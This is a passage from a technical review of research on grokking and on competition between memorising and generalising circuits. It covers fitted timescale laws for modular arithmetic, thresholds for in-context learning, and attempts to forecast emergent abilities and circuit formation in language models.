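Accuracy thresholds are also an imperfect sign of when a circuit forms. In one network of width 128, the frequencies that dominated the trained network already had twice an even share by epoch 40. Accuracy reached 99% on the training pairs at epoch 55 and on unseen pairs at epoch 95. The network was therefore already learning the rule before it had fitted its training data. Removing the dominant frequencies from the output layers of ten trained networks lowered median accuracy over all pairs from 99.5% to 53%. Half of those pairs were training examples, so a surviving lookup table could account for most of the remaining accuracy, but so could weaker frequencies. Scoring the training pairs and the unseen pairs separately would help distinguish these explanations.

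### What changed between versions

In the abstract presented at the ICML machine-learning conference, Song and Ye wrote that grokking emerges "close to the parameter scale where these timescales intersect". In the first full version, they went further and described the offset between crossing and onset as a single correction that did not depend on the prime. They also said that the framework held within each setting in all six of their robustness tests.

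The current version withdraws most of this. It treats the offset as an empirical quantity that varies with the setting, and reports how often the crossing or onset could not be found. The result for the ten main primes, previously a rank correlation of 0.976, hardly changed, so the revision mainly affects how widely the finding applies.

### The fitted laws at a prime of 113

To forecast beyond the networks they had trained, Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time. P is the parameter count, p is the prime, and A and B are fitted constants:

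generalisation time = A × p^(−0.45) × P^(−1.109)

memorisation time = B × e^(15.47 f)

The exponent in the second formula is higher than the 11.1 above because this fit leaves out networks with a lot of spare capacity. Doubling the parameter count cuts generalisation time by a little over half.

If x stands for 15.47 f, the two times are equal when

x − 1.109 ln x = R

where R depends only on the prime. Working back from the published results gives R ≈ 2.14 for p = 113. The left side is large when x is very small and when x is large, with a minimum of 0.99 in between, so this equation has two solutions, x ≈ 3.54 and x ≈ 0.169. To turn them into parameter counts, recall that f = 55,200/P, so

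P = 15.47 × 55,200 / x

The lower crossing is then at about 241,000 parameters and the upper one at about 5.1 million.

| | Parameters | Width | Share of capacity filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table just fits | 55,200 | 38 | 100% |
| All ten seeds grok | 138,000 or fewer | 62 or less | 40% or more |
| Lower crossing | 241,000 | 83 | 23% |
| Upper crossing | 5.1 million | 394 | 1% |

The capacity figure of 0.785 bits per parameter does not affect the two crossings. The exponent is 15.47 × K/(0.785 P), where K is the number of bits in the labels and P is the number of parameters, and the fit determines only the ratio 15.47/0.785. With a capacity of 2.16 bits per parameter, the fitted coefficient of 15.47 would be 2.75 times as large and the crossings would not move. The crossings depend on the number of bits to memorise per parameter and on how quickly memorisation slows as that number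 grows.

At this prime the lower crossing is at least 75% above the observed onset. Part of any such gap may depend on how one measures training accuracy. Song and Ye averaged it over each epoch with dropout on. Measured at the end of the epoch with dropout off, memorisation is 2 to 14 times faster, which under the fitted laws would move the lower crossing to between 123,000 and 190,000 parameters. The onset would probably fall too, because it also depends on when training accuracy reaches 99%. A forecaster therefore has to measure training accuracy the same way at every model size.

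The upper crossing is probably an artefact of the formulas. As networks grow, the memorisation formula levels off at B epochs, while the generalisation formula keeps falling towards zero and must eventually drop below it. Real generalisation time cannot fall forever, and in Song and Ye's fixed-learning-rate experiments, very wide networks became slower. At a prime of 149, the formulas put the upper crossing at around 3.5 million parameters, but networks with 32 million still had an average delay of 36 epochs (although at least one seed had none). The fit also used only networks in which the data would fill at least 22% of capacity, a range that barely includes the lower crossing at 23% and is far from the upper one at 1%.

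### The prime beyond which grokking should disappear

A larger prime raises the number of bits to memorise and lowers the generalisation time in epochs. Both changes shrink the range of sizes in which memorisation is faster. According to the fitted laws, the lower and upper crossings meet at a prime of 167.9 and about 1.8 million parameters, and no network memorises first at larger primes. The 95% interval for this prime, 149 to 193, reflects variation among the ten fitted primes but not the uncertainty about whether the formulas still apply. They may not hold at the meeting point, where the data would fill only 7% of capacity, well outside the fitted range.

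The extrapolation did fairly well for primes just below the limit. Song and Ye measured both times directly at eleven larger primes, using five seeds for each size. The table converts some of their results into millions of parameters.

| Prime | Crossing from fitted laws | Measured crossing | Onset with five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| 157 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 163 | 1.20 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
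| 167 | 1.55 | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| 173 | none | 1.74 | 1.82 |
| 181 | none | 2.51 | 3.39 |
| 191 | none | 10.0 | 4.27 |
| 197 | none | 12.3 | 3.31 |

For primes up to 167, the crossing predicted by the fitted laws was within a factor of 1.24 of the measured crossing and a factor of about 1.7 of the onset. This is the closest the study comes to a real forecast, though the analysis was retrospective. Beyond 168 the laws failed, because the measured curves still crossed at every prime tested. However, the crossing at 197 is uncertain and was absent from 16% of the statistical resamples.

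The larger experiment, with ten seeds per size, fits the prediction better. The exceptions are the five network sizes mentioned earlier, three at a prime of 173 and one each at 181 and 191. A simpler forecast, a power law fitted to the ten original onsets, would have done worse at a prime of 197. It predicts that grokking starts at about 810,000 parameters, but at that prime none of the 18 sizes in the original grid, from 110,000 to 10 million parameters, showed a delay in all ten seeds.

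The evidence still doesn't show that grokking disappears at 197. At a width of 316, which Song and Ye tested separately, the ten delays were 1, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0 epochs. The first five seeds alone would count as an onset, and the 3.31 million in the table comes from them. All ten together would not, because two seeds had no delay. Requiring a delay in every seed gets stricter as the number of seeds grows. If each seed has an 80% chance of a delay, five seeds will all show one 33% of the time, but ten seeds only 11%.

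Counting in whole epochs may add to the effect. With batches of 512, an epoch contains 13 updates at a prime of 113 and 38 at a prime of 197. A lag of 30 updates would last more than two epochs at 113 but less than one at 197, where it could be recorded as zero. Repeating the analysis in updates would show how much of the disappearance is due to counting in epochs.

One prediction about direction did hold, which was that grokking would return at 197 with a smaller training fraction, because there is less to memorise. With five seeds, the onset appeared at about 760,000 parameters when networks trained on 40% of the pairs, 210,000 with 30%, and 110,000 with 25%.

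### A much weaker effect of width

The width exponent of −0.27 given earlier comes from *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, in which Anish Kataria tested 384 combinations of two tasks, three widths, and four values each of training fraction, learning rate and weight decay. Of the 356 runs that completed, 297 generalised within 150,000 steps. Generalisation time also fell as learning rate and weight decay increased, with exponents of −0.50 and −0.64 respectively.

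The networks had between 100,000 and 960,000 parameters, so the width exponent is equivalent to a parameter-count exponent of about −0.17, compared with −1.109 in Song and Ye's law. This difference greatly affects forecasts of size. To generalise in half the time, a network needs 1.9 times as many parameters under Song and Ye's law, but must be 13 times as wide under Kataria's.

The architectures and training settings differ, but the range of sizes may matter more. Song and Ye's fit includes many networks that were barely large enough for the task, where extra parameters help most, whereas Kataria's narrowest networks had a width of 128. When Song and Ye traced four of their own networks, with widths from 64 to 512, generalisation time fell only slowly, as width to the power −0.12. This is weak evidence, because each width had one seed and the times did not fall steadily, but it suggests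 that a single power law overstates how much size helps larger networks. That would also explain why the upper crossing did not appear.

Measuring the training budget in computation instead of steps can reverse the conclusion. In Kataria's networks, computation per step grows roughly with the square of the width, so the total computation needed to generalise grows with width to the power 1.73. Wider networks learn the rule in fewer steps but use more computation. A wide network is therefore more likely to have learned the rule by the end of a fixed number of steps, while a narrow one is more likely to have learned it within a fixed amount of computation. Under Song and Ye's law, larger networks need fewer epochs, which almost cancels the extra computation per epoch if that computation is proportional to the parameter count.

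Kataria's formula predicts time fairly well. When it was fitted to two of the three widths and tested on the third, the median error was a factor of 1.4, and one run in ten was off by more than a factor of 2.5. But it does not predict whether a network memorises first, so predicting a crossover size also requires a matching formula for memorisation time.

Kataria also reports a sharp boundary at a weight decay of about 1. Nearly every run at or above it generalised, whereas fewer than 60% did at 0.1. Kataria conjectures that memorisation is stable below the boundary and that more training would not help. The evidence for this is weak, since some runs below the boundary did generalise and no run continued past 150,000 steps.

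Slow training does not obviously explain the failures either. One configuration with a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 0.3 and 97% of the data generalised after 1,060 steps. For 30% of the data and a weight decay of 0.1, the formula scales this to about 23,000 steps, well within the budget. But the formula was fitted only to successful runs, so the failed runs may have been much slower than it predicts, or they may have been stuck. Rounding errors could have caused them to get stuck, since Prieto and colleagues found that such errors can stop learning altogether when there is no weight decay. Running the failed configurations for longer, with corrected arithmetic, would distinguish between these explanations.

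### Results within a budget and results at convergence

Efficiency theory and the timescale laws are compatible, because efficiency concerns which circuit is ahead after unlimited training and learning speed concerns which one forms first. Song and Ye trained on half of all pairs, which is above every published threshold for modular addition in the earlier comparison. If division is similar, fully trained networks both above and below their crossover size should end up with the rule, and the crossover marks a change in which circuit forms first.

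The learning times do affect the final network if training stops early. For p = 113, both times are about 150 epochs at the lower crossing, according to the formula with the exponent of 11.1. Combining that with the exponent for generalisation time gives rough estimates of the smallest network that can finish learning each circuit within a budget:

| Training budget | Lookup table finished from | Rule finished from | Sizes that end with only the lookup table |
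|---|---|---|---|
| 50 epochs | 430,000 parameters | 660,000 | 430,000 to 660,000 |
| 100 epochs | 290,000 | 360,000 | 290,000 to 360,000 |
| 300 epochs | 190,000 | 130,000 | none |

With a budget of 50 epochs, the final circuit changes from lookup table to rule at about 660,000 parameters. Doubling the budget almost halves that size. Beyond about 150 epochs there is no such change, because any network that has had time to memorise has also had time to learn the rule. (The table ignores the doubtful upper crossing and treats the real training data as if it were as hard to memorise as random labels.)

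This also reconciles model-wise grokking with Song and Ye's result. Davies and colleagues compared networks after a fixed number of training steps and found that larger ones had progressed further, so increasing size favoured the rule. Song and Ye looked at which circuit was learned first, and there increasing size favoured the lookup table. Both results follow if larger networks learn both circuits faster but memorisation speeds up more than learning the rule does.

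Theory supports keeping the two questions separate. *To Grok Grokking* proves that a simple linear model trained with weight decay first overfits, then generalises badly for a long time, and eventually reaches arbitrarily small error. The training settings can lengthen or remove the delay.

The fixed-norm experiment by Truong and colleagues shows that stopping training too early can be misleading. Raising the norm by 20% above its usual value multiplies the time to grok by about 4.5 under their law for networks without attention, and by about 20 under their law for a network with attention and no normalisation. In both cases, an experimenter who stopped at four times the usual training time would wrongly conclude that a high norm prevents grokking.

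Efficiency can also influence speed, which gives a possible bridge between the two approaches. In their norm-separation study, Truong and colleagues derived that the delay between memorising and generalising is proportional to

ln(squared norm after memorising / squared norm after grokking) / (learning rate × weight decay)

The logarithm measures how far the weights have to shrink, and the denominator measures how fast weight decay shrinks them. The norm ratios range from 7.5 to 28.5 and their logarithms from 2.0 to 3.3, so a nearly fourfold increase in the ratio lengthens the delay by only about two thirds. A method based on this law estimated the delay from measurements taken at memorisation, with an average error of 35% over 60 seeds.

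The law implies that doubling the weight decay halves the delay, and their own runs fit this. Weight decay had a weaker effect in Song and Ye's networks, where generalisation time scaled as weight decay to the power −0.51, so doubling the weight decay cut it by only 30%. Kataria's exponent of −0.64 lies between that and the law's −1. Normalisation layers may account for part of the difference. In Song and Ye's simplified network, the exponent for the delay was −1.04 without normalisation and −0.46 with full normalisation. But Kataria's networks, as the paper describes them, have no normalisation layers, so something else must also affect the exponent.

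Using this law to forecast model size requires knowing how the norm ratio changes with network width. Truong and colleagues derived that the ratio does not depend on the prime, but all 293 of their runs used a width of 128.

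## Forecasts for models that learn from their context

In-context learning is the ability to do a new task from examples in the prompt without changing the network's parameters. Memorising and generalising circuits compete here too, but in some networks they are in separate components, so researchers can measure each on its own. This allows a cleaner forecast than Song and Ye's crossing, which came partly from the same training runs as the outcome it predicted.

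### Recalling a task or inferring it

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple test bed in which each task is an urn with its own mix of coloured balls. A training sequence is a series of draws from one urn, and the network predicts the next colour. Task diversity is the number of different urns in training.

The network can memorise the training urns, use the draws to infer which one it is facing, and recall that urn's mix. Alternatively, it can generalise by counting the colours in the prompt. Suppose there are two training urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red, with the rest of the balls blue. After three red balls and one blue, the memorising strategy gives the first urn a 94% probability, and so gives red a 76% probability on the next draw. The counting strategy, which adds one imaginary ball of each colour, gives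 red a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%. If the draws came from the first urn, memorising gives the better prediction, because 76% is closer to that urn's 80%.

If a new urn is half red and the first 100 draws give 52 red balls and 48 blue, the memorising strategy assigns a 99.6% probability to the draws coming from the first urn. It therefore predicts red with 80% probability, while counting gives red a probability of 52%.

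Unlike a lookup table for addition, a memorising circuit of this kind handles unseen sequences from its training tasks and fails only on new tasks. It also has a lower training loss than the generalising circuit, whereas in modular addition both circuits can fit the training data perfectly, so it is surprising that the generalising circuit ever becomes dominant.

Strategies that learn from the prompt overtake memorisation when there are enough training tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers on linear regression problems, each with eight hidden coefficients. The networks behaved like the memorising strategy when trained on few problems, but with many they matched ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the coefficients from the examples in the prompt.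 The switch occurred between 16,384 and 32,768 problems. Training on more sequences per problem moved the network away from ridge regression below that point and closer to it above.

### Two components that learn separately

In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) explained such a threshold in a small classification network. They assigned one of two labels to each of K random items. Each prompt contains 100 labelled items followed by an unlabelled copy of one of them, which the network has to label. It can remember the label from training, or it can find the matching item in the prompt and copy its label. Prompts made of new items test copying, while prompts that contain no match test memory.

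The network has one attention layer followed by a feed-forward part. It memorised when there were far fewer than about 10,000 items and copied when there were far more. Near the threshold, some random seeds produced a network that copied and others produced one that memorised, with hardly any in between.

Nguyen and Reddy built a simplified model in which the feed-forward part receives only the final item, attention does only the copying, and their logits are added. Early in training, copying strengthens at a rate proportional to c/n, where n is the number of labelled items in the prompt and c is the average probability that the feed-forward part assigns to the wrong label. This probability starts at about one half and falls as the feed-forward part memorises, so memorisation slows the growth of copying by removing the errors that would train it. Until copying suddenly forms, it has almost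 no effect on memorisation.

From this they derived a condition for copying to form:

copying time < memorisation time

The copying time is how long copying would take to form if the feed-forward part could memorise nothing. The memorisation time here is 2c added up over unlimited training, so it measures how much error memorisation leaves for copying to learn from. (Song and Ye's memorisation time is a different measure.)

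A hypothetical example shows why intermediate outcomes are rare. Suppose c decays exponentially, so that the memorisation time equals the decay time. If the memorisation time is twice the copying time, copying forms after 1.4 copying times. The wait rises to 2.6 copying times when the ratio is 1.1, and to 4.7 when it is 1.01. If the memorisation time is no longer than the copying time, copying never forms. Only a very narrow range of ratios gives a long wait, so most networks learn to copy fairly soon or not at all. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds near the threshold and found this split.

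### Is the limit capacity or speed?

The memorisation time also shows what limits memorisation. If the feed-forward part is too small to store all the labels, its error never disappears, so the memorisation time is infinite and copying eventually forms, however slowly. If the memorisation time is finite, the feed-forward part can store all the labels, and the outcome depends on which component learns faster.

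Nguyen and Reddy trained the feed-forward part alone on 500 to 50,000 items. Its error fell fast enough for the memorisation time to be finite throughout this range, which includes the threshold of about 10,000 items. The network therefore switched to copying while it still had the capacity to memorise.

Every run ends, so a finite result from the test depends partly on how the error continues to fall afterwards. The memorisation time can also be infinite even if the network is large enough. If an item's frequency falls no faster than in inverse proportion to its rank, as word frequencies roughly do, rare items that the network has not memorised dominate the loss.

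### A forecast from one component

In these separate runs, the memorisation time grew as K^0.7. The theory also says that the copying time is proportional to n, the length of the prompt. At the threshold K* the two times are equal, so

K*^0.7 ∝ n, which gives K* ∝ n^(1/0.7) = n^1.43

Nguyen and Reddy then trained complete transformers with prompts of different lengths and found an exponent of 1.41. This means that doubling the prompt length multiplies the threshold by 2.66, close to the predicted 2.69. The agreement is better evidence than a curve fitted to observed takeovers, because the 0.7 used in the prediction came from networks that had no attention layer and so could not copy.

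The forecast gives the slope of the curve but not its height, so a forecaster still has to measure at least one threshold. The height is also sensitive to the starting parameters. In the theory, raising the initial strength of attention to matching items by 0.5 roughly halves the threshold.

Theory can sometimes predict the value of the threshold too. For a simplified attention model, *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) calculates that memorisation should give way to generalisation at about 40 tasks, and in its experiments the change occurs between 24 and 48. Any such figure depends on how the threshold is defined. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) defines it as the point where the test error is six times the training error, and describes the result as a rough estimate.

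Nguyen and Reddy forecast the effect of prompt length, not model size. To forecast the effect of size, one could measure how long feed-forward parts of several widths take to memorise. If doubling the width cut this time by 20% and left the copying time unchanged, the threshold would rise by a factor of 1.25^1.43, or about 38%, so a wider network would need more items before it learned to copy. Nguyen and Reddy caution that larger models may contain many sub-circuits and natural tasks may not separate memorisation from generalisation so clearly.

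Copying can also disappear after it has become dominant. When the attention layer had stronger weight decay than the feed-forward part, the network slowly kept memorising and eventually lost the ability to copy. Predicting when this happens requires a theory of the whole training run.

### Weighing loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues proposed such a theory. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising strategies' predictions. If p is the weight on memorising, its log-odds are

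ln(p/(1 − p)) = γ × T^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

The first term is the evidence for memorising. T is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on training sequences, a gap that shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The second term penalises complexity. K_M and K_G are the sizes in bits of the smallest compressed files that hold each strategy's code and data, and the memorising file includes every stored task.

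Three constants have to be fitted to the network's behaviour: γ sets how much each step counts, α makes later steps count for less, and β sets how heavily complexity weighs. (This α has nothing to do with weight decay.)

They tested the formula on urns, linear regression and a classification task similar to Nguyen and Reddy's. For each combination of prompt length, task dimension and feed-forward width, they trained 11 networks on 4 to 4,096 tasks and mapped behaviour against training steps and task diversity, producing 72 maps in total. They fitted the three constants on 80% of the points and kept the rest for testing.

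On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on regression, agreed with 92% of them on classification, and had a rank correlation of 0.97 with them on urns. The formula has only three constants and the map has hundreds of points, so this close fit is good evidence for the shape of the formula.

The complexity measure is less well supported. On three of the classification maps, the compressed files for the two strategies were about the same size when there were few tasks, yet the networks clearly tended to memorise. Evidently, a strategy whose code compresses well is not always easy for a transformer to learn. Wurgaft and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the size of the generalising code by five.

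### When memorisation takes over

The two strategies have equal weight when the log-odds are zero. Solving for T gives the takeover time:

T* = [ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β) / (γ × ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

The table gives a worked example with invented figures. The generalising program takes 4,000 bits, and the memorising program takes 4,000 plus 256 for each task. I set γ to 10 and α to 0.5, which makes the outer exponent 2.

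| | 64 tasks, β = 0.50 | 256 tasks, β = 0.50 | 256 tasks, β = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising program, in bits | 20,384 | 69,536 | 69,536 |
| Complexity penalty | 55.1 | 138.9 | 75.7 |
| Loss advantage of memorising, ΔL | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Takeover step, T* | 12,000 | 309,000 | 92,000 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks delays the takeover about 25-fold, because the penalty rises while the loss advantage falls. A network trained for 100,000 steps would end up memorising 64 tasks but would still generalise with 256. If β were a tenth lower, it would memorise the 256 tasks too, so a forecast needs an accurate value of β.

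Takeover times in the urn experiments did rise faster than the number of tasks. To observe takeovers at 256 and 512 tasks, Wurgaft and colleagues extended training to 2 million and 10 million steps and gradually lowered the learning rate. The last two observed takeovers departed from the predicted curve because the networks moved towards memorisation more slowly than the formula implies. With a constant learning rate, some networks levelled off before fully switching to memorisation.

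The formula also bears on a disagreement about whether generalisation lasts. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training time of a small network and found the threshold in the same place, which suggested that networks above it would keep approaching ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks above the threshold approach both strategies at once, but the memorising one faster. If that continues, memorisation eventually takes over in those networks too. But with enough tasks, ΔL is close to zero, and the takeover could take longer than any feasible training run.

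### What width changes

As Wurgaft and colleagues widened the feed-forward layers, networks continued to memorise at higher task diversities, and the fitted β fell exponentially. One interpretation is that the penalty on complexity is weaker in larger networks.

This result describes the effect of width but does not test a forecast of it. The paper fits the constants separately for each map, and its held-out points are other combinations of training steps and task diversity at the same width. It does not report using values of β from narrow networks to predict the behaviour of a wider one. A test would fit the decline of β with width on the narrower networks, fit α and γ the same way in case they also change, and then predict T* for a wider network before training it.

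β cannot follow the exponential curve very far unless the other constants change. Suppose that β is 0.50 at width 256 and 0.45 at width 512, and that it falls by another 10% with every further 256 units. At width 4,096 it would be about 0.10. With the other figures for 256 tasks unchanged, memorisation would take over after about five steps, before the network could have learned anything.

The results of Raventós and colleagues also suggest that the effect of width is limited. Their small network had 4 layers of width 64, or roughly 200,000 parameters, and a threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Their standard network had 8 layers of width 128, or about 1.6 million parameters, and a threshold about eight times higher. With 8,192 tasks, more data per task would therefore push the small network towards generalising and the standard one towards memorising.

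Making the small network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but making the standard network wider did not. A forecaster who extrapolated the eightfold rise would have predicted a further increase that did not happen. (They varied the width of the whole network, while Wurgaft and colleagues varied only the feed-forward layers, so the two results are not directly comparable.)

A complexity measure that took the architecture into account might remove the need to refit β at every width. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) uses one from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers models in which many parameter settings give the same behaviour. The measure, called the local learning coefficient, is an effective parameter count estimated from how much the loss rises when a trained network's parameters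 are slightly perturbed. In this theory, the loss advantage of memorising grows in proportion to the number of samples, while its complexity penalty grows only with the logarithm of that number, so the simpler solution leads at first and the more accurate one later. A forecaster can compress the code for ridge regression before training anything, but has to train a network of the target size to measure its coefficient. Carroll and colleagues could measure the coefficient only for the strategy that each network ended with, and they used their formula only for qualitative predictions. The estimate for memorising networks also unexpectedly stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks.

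### Four competitors

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied a task with four competing mechanisms. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states. The network could use:

- *1-Gen*, which predicts from how often each state has occurred in the prompt.
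- *2-Gen*, which looks at what followed earlier occurrences of the current state. It uses an induction head.
- *1-Mem*, which identifies the training chain from how often each state occurs and recalls its probabilities.
- *2-Mem*, which identifies the chain from pairs of neighbouring states.

Every network began with 1-Gen. What came next depended on the number of training chains:

| Training chains | Order in which the mechanisms dominate |
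|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | 1-Gen, 1-Mem, 2-Mem |
| About 94 to 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen, 2-Mem |
| More than about 7,000 | 1-Gen, 2-Gen |

The first threshold depends on how quickly the network learns each mechanism, because below it 1-Mem forms before 2-Gen can. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of 2-Gen without changing the architecture, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by telling the network which chain it was seeing, the threshold rose about tenfold. A forecaster who measured only the most accurate mechanism of each kind, 2-Gen and 2-Mem, would have compared the wrong pair, because this threshold depends on 1-Mem rather than 2-Mem.

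The second threshold appears to depend on capacity, and it is harder to locate because a network that has not memorised yet might do so with more training. Gibson and colleagues measured how long 2-Gen lasted before memorisation took over, and extrapolated that this time would become infinite at about 7,000 chains. Extrapolating from the share of chains that the network memorised gave about 5,000. The two estimates are close enough to support the idea that a limit exists, but its position remains uncertain.

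They built a reduced version of the 2-Mem circuit to see what sets the limit. An encoder turns each pair of neighbouring states into a list of numbers, the network averages these lists into a task vector that indicates the chain, and a decoder turns the task vector and the current state into a prediction. The limit grew roughly exponentially with the length of the task vector, up to about 100 numbers, enough to hold all 10 × 10 transition probabilities. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the limit tenfold, while adding a layer to the encoder barely changed it. Parameter count alone is therefore a poor predictor of the limit. A forecaster needs to know which component is the bottleneck and how it grows with the model.

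The reduced circuit also makes it harder to name the competing circuits. With a long enough task vector and enough chains, it stopped recalling chains and learned to generalise, without an induction head. The same structure can therefore support either strategy, depending on the training data.

*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) questions whether two separate circuits compete. It argues that the generalising solution is approximately a simplified version of the memorising one, and that the network passes through it on the way to memorising. On this account, generalisation fades because the network is still fitting its training data when it generalises. If so, the forecaster has to predict how far a network of a given size gets along this one path, and measuring two circuits separately would not help.

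For Markov chains, the evidence favours distinct circuits, though other tasks may be different. Gibson and colleagues found that 2-Gen uses the second attention layer to search for matching states, while 2-Mem uses it to average over the whole prompt. When they replaced the task vector from one chain with the task vector from another, the network's predictions followed the second chain.

### Why size can favour either circuit

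In the urn and regression experiments, larger networks memorised more, at least up to a point. In modular addition, Huang and colleagues found that wider networks needed fewer examples to learn the rule, though Zhu and colleagues found the opposite on film reviews. These findings can all be true because the experiments used different losses, data and training budgets.

Whether one circuit has a lasting advantage in loss may matter most. In modular addition neither does, so the simpler or more efficient circuit should dominate in the long run, and reducing the weight of complexity does not change which circuit is simpler. In the urn task the memorising strategy has a lower loss and complexity only delays its takeover, so a network that penalises complexity less switches to memorising sooner.

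The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues describes this long-run difference but not grokking. Carroll and colleagues point out that in their similar trade-off, the model moves from a simple solution to a complex one, which is the reverse of grokking.

What counts as generalising also depends on the data. For addition it means answering unseen pairs, and for urns it means handling unseen urns. A large network that has memorised every training urn does very well on new draws from those urns, so testing it only on them would not reveal that it fails on new urns.

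Greater size can even help both circuits on similar data. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained networks on reasoning tasks with some wrong labels. Wider networks memorised the wrong labels better, but a task with two reasoning steps also needed a larger network to generalise well. After memorising, the networks still computed the correct answer in their early layers and overwrote it in later ones, so one circuit can take over the output without removing the other.

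Changing the training budget can reverse the effect of size, even with the same data and loss. In the invented example with 256 tasks, suppose the generalising circuit forms at step 60,000 in a smaller network and step 20,000 in a larger one. If β is 0.50 in the smaller network and 0.45 in the larger one, memorisation takes over at steps 309,000 and 92,000 respectively.

| Training stops at step | Smaller network | Larger network |
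|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | has learned neither | generalises |
| 80,000 | generalises | generalises |
| 200,000 | generalises | memorises |
| 400,000 | memorises | memorises |

An experimenter would conclude that larger networks generalise if training stopped at step 40,000, but that they memorise if it stopped at step 200,000. If there were so many tasks that memorising gave barely lower loss than generalising, both networks would still be generalising at step 400,000.

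## What forecasts of new abilities in language models can and cannot tell

Most forecasts for language models predict a score, such as accuracy on a benchmark, rather than which circuit produces it. A forecast of a new ability predicts when models will start doing better than chance on some task. Forecasting a takeover means predicting when a different circuit will start producing the answers, which may not change the score.

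### Takeovers that leave the score unchanged

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers with about 86 million parameters to complete patterns. A prompt might contain the example "dog cat cat" and then "sun hat". The example follows the pattern ABB, so the right continuation is "hat". After "dog cat dog", which follows ABA, it would be "sun". (The real experiments used arbitrary tokens.)

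A network can solve this symbolically, by representing the third token as a repeat of the first or the second, whatever the tokens are. It can also use statistics of individual tokens. To tell the two methods apart, Li and Webb averaged the network's internal activity at the third token over 1,000 prompts for each pattern. They then added the difference between the two averages to the activity on new prompts. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which this addition makes the network give the other pattern's answer.

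Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens had a flip rate of only 5% when they first reached 95% accuracy. With 500 tokens or more, the rate was close to 100% at the same accuracy. When training of the small-vocabulary networks continued long after accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply, so this takeover was not visible in the accuracy. Li and Webb used no weight decay in these experiments, so something other than a penalty on the parameter norm must have caused the switch.

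A specially designed test can sometimes expose the difference. Li and Webb trained other networks on data in which each token played only one role, A or B. With 100 tokens, these networks did well on similar prompts but failed when the roles were swapped. But to design such a test, a researcher has to know which shortcut to look for.

### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning

It is easier to forecast a new ability than to forecast when one circuit will overtake another, because anyone can check the score afterwards. In an early success, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used models that all performed at about chance on a benchmark to predict when stronger models would begin to improve. Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task, made the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in even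 weaker ones.

They measured a model's scale by its pretraining loss L, its average error in predicting ordinary text, and described its accuracy as

accuracy = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Accuracy stays at the floor B until the loss falls to E, and then rises with slope A. The point of emergence, E, depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^r + C

Snell and colleagues fitted all the constants together, then reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This predicted the loss at which a model would acquire the ability without fine-tuning.

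They fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with the results of 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On four benchmarks of general knowledge, school mathematics, common sense and grammar, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true point of emergence. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, as it is throughout this report.) They also left out the stronger checkpoints to test how early they could have predicted emergence. They could predict it 4.3 times ahead in training computation for general knowledge and 3.9 times ahead for mathematics, but only about twice ahead for the other two. Some forecasts from weaker checkpoints failed.

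An error of 0.1 nats can mean a large error in model size. The LLaMA 2 models, which have up to 70 billion parameters, all did no better than about chance on a set of hard programming problems. Snell and colleagues predicted that the ability to solve them would emerge 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters. At that rate, an error of 0.1 nats changes the predicted number of parameters by a factor of about 2.8. They could not check the prediction because nobody had trained a larger model in that series.

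Using loss as the measure of scale is a more basic problem for predicting a takeover. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored alike at the same loss, even after fine-tuning. This makes the ability easier to forecast, but two models with the same loss and the same score can still use different circuits. Snell and colleagues also do not know whether fine-tuning speeds up an internal change or brings out something the model can already do. Fine-tuning might even build a circuit that larger models never use, so a forecast that correctly predicts the score could still be wrong about the mechanism.

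### Forecasting from an internal precursor

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, came closer to a takeover forecast by predicting when a circuit called an induction head would form. The forecast is for training time within a run, not for model size. An induction head depends on an earlier component called a previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it.

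Howe trained two-layer transformers on an artificial language and recorded when the previous-token head passed a fixed strength and when the network could copy repeated sequences. In 30 runs that differed only in their random seed, copying appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, typically 975 steps after the head passed that strength. Networks whose head passed it earlier almost always learned to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the runs equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning.

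The fixed delay did not survive changes in training settings. Halving either the learning rate or the batch size more than doubled it. Howe therefore proposed a ratio, based on 80 runs with various settings and languages:

time of copying ≈ 1.19 × time of precursor

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36. If the precursor appears at step 5,000, copying should follow at about step 5,950, and probably between 5,550 and 6,800.

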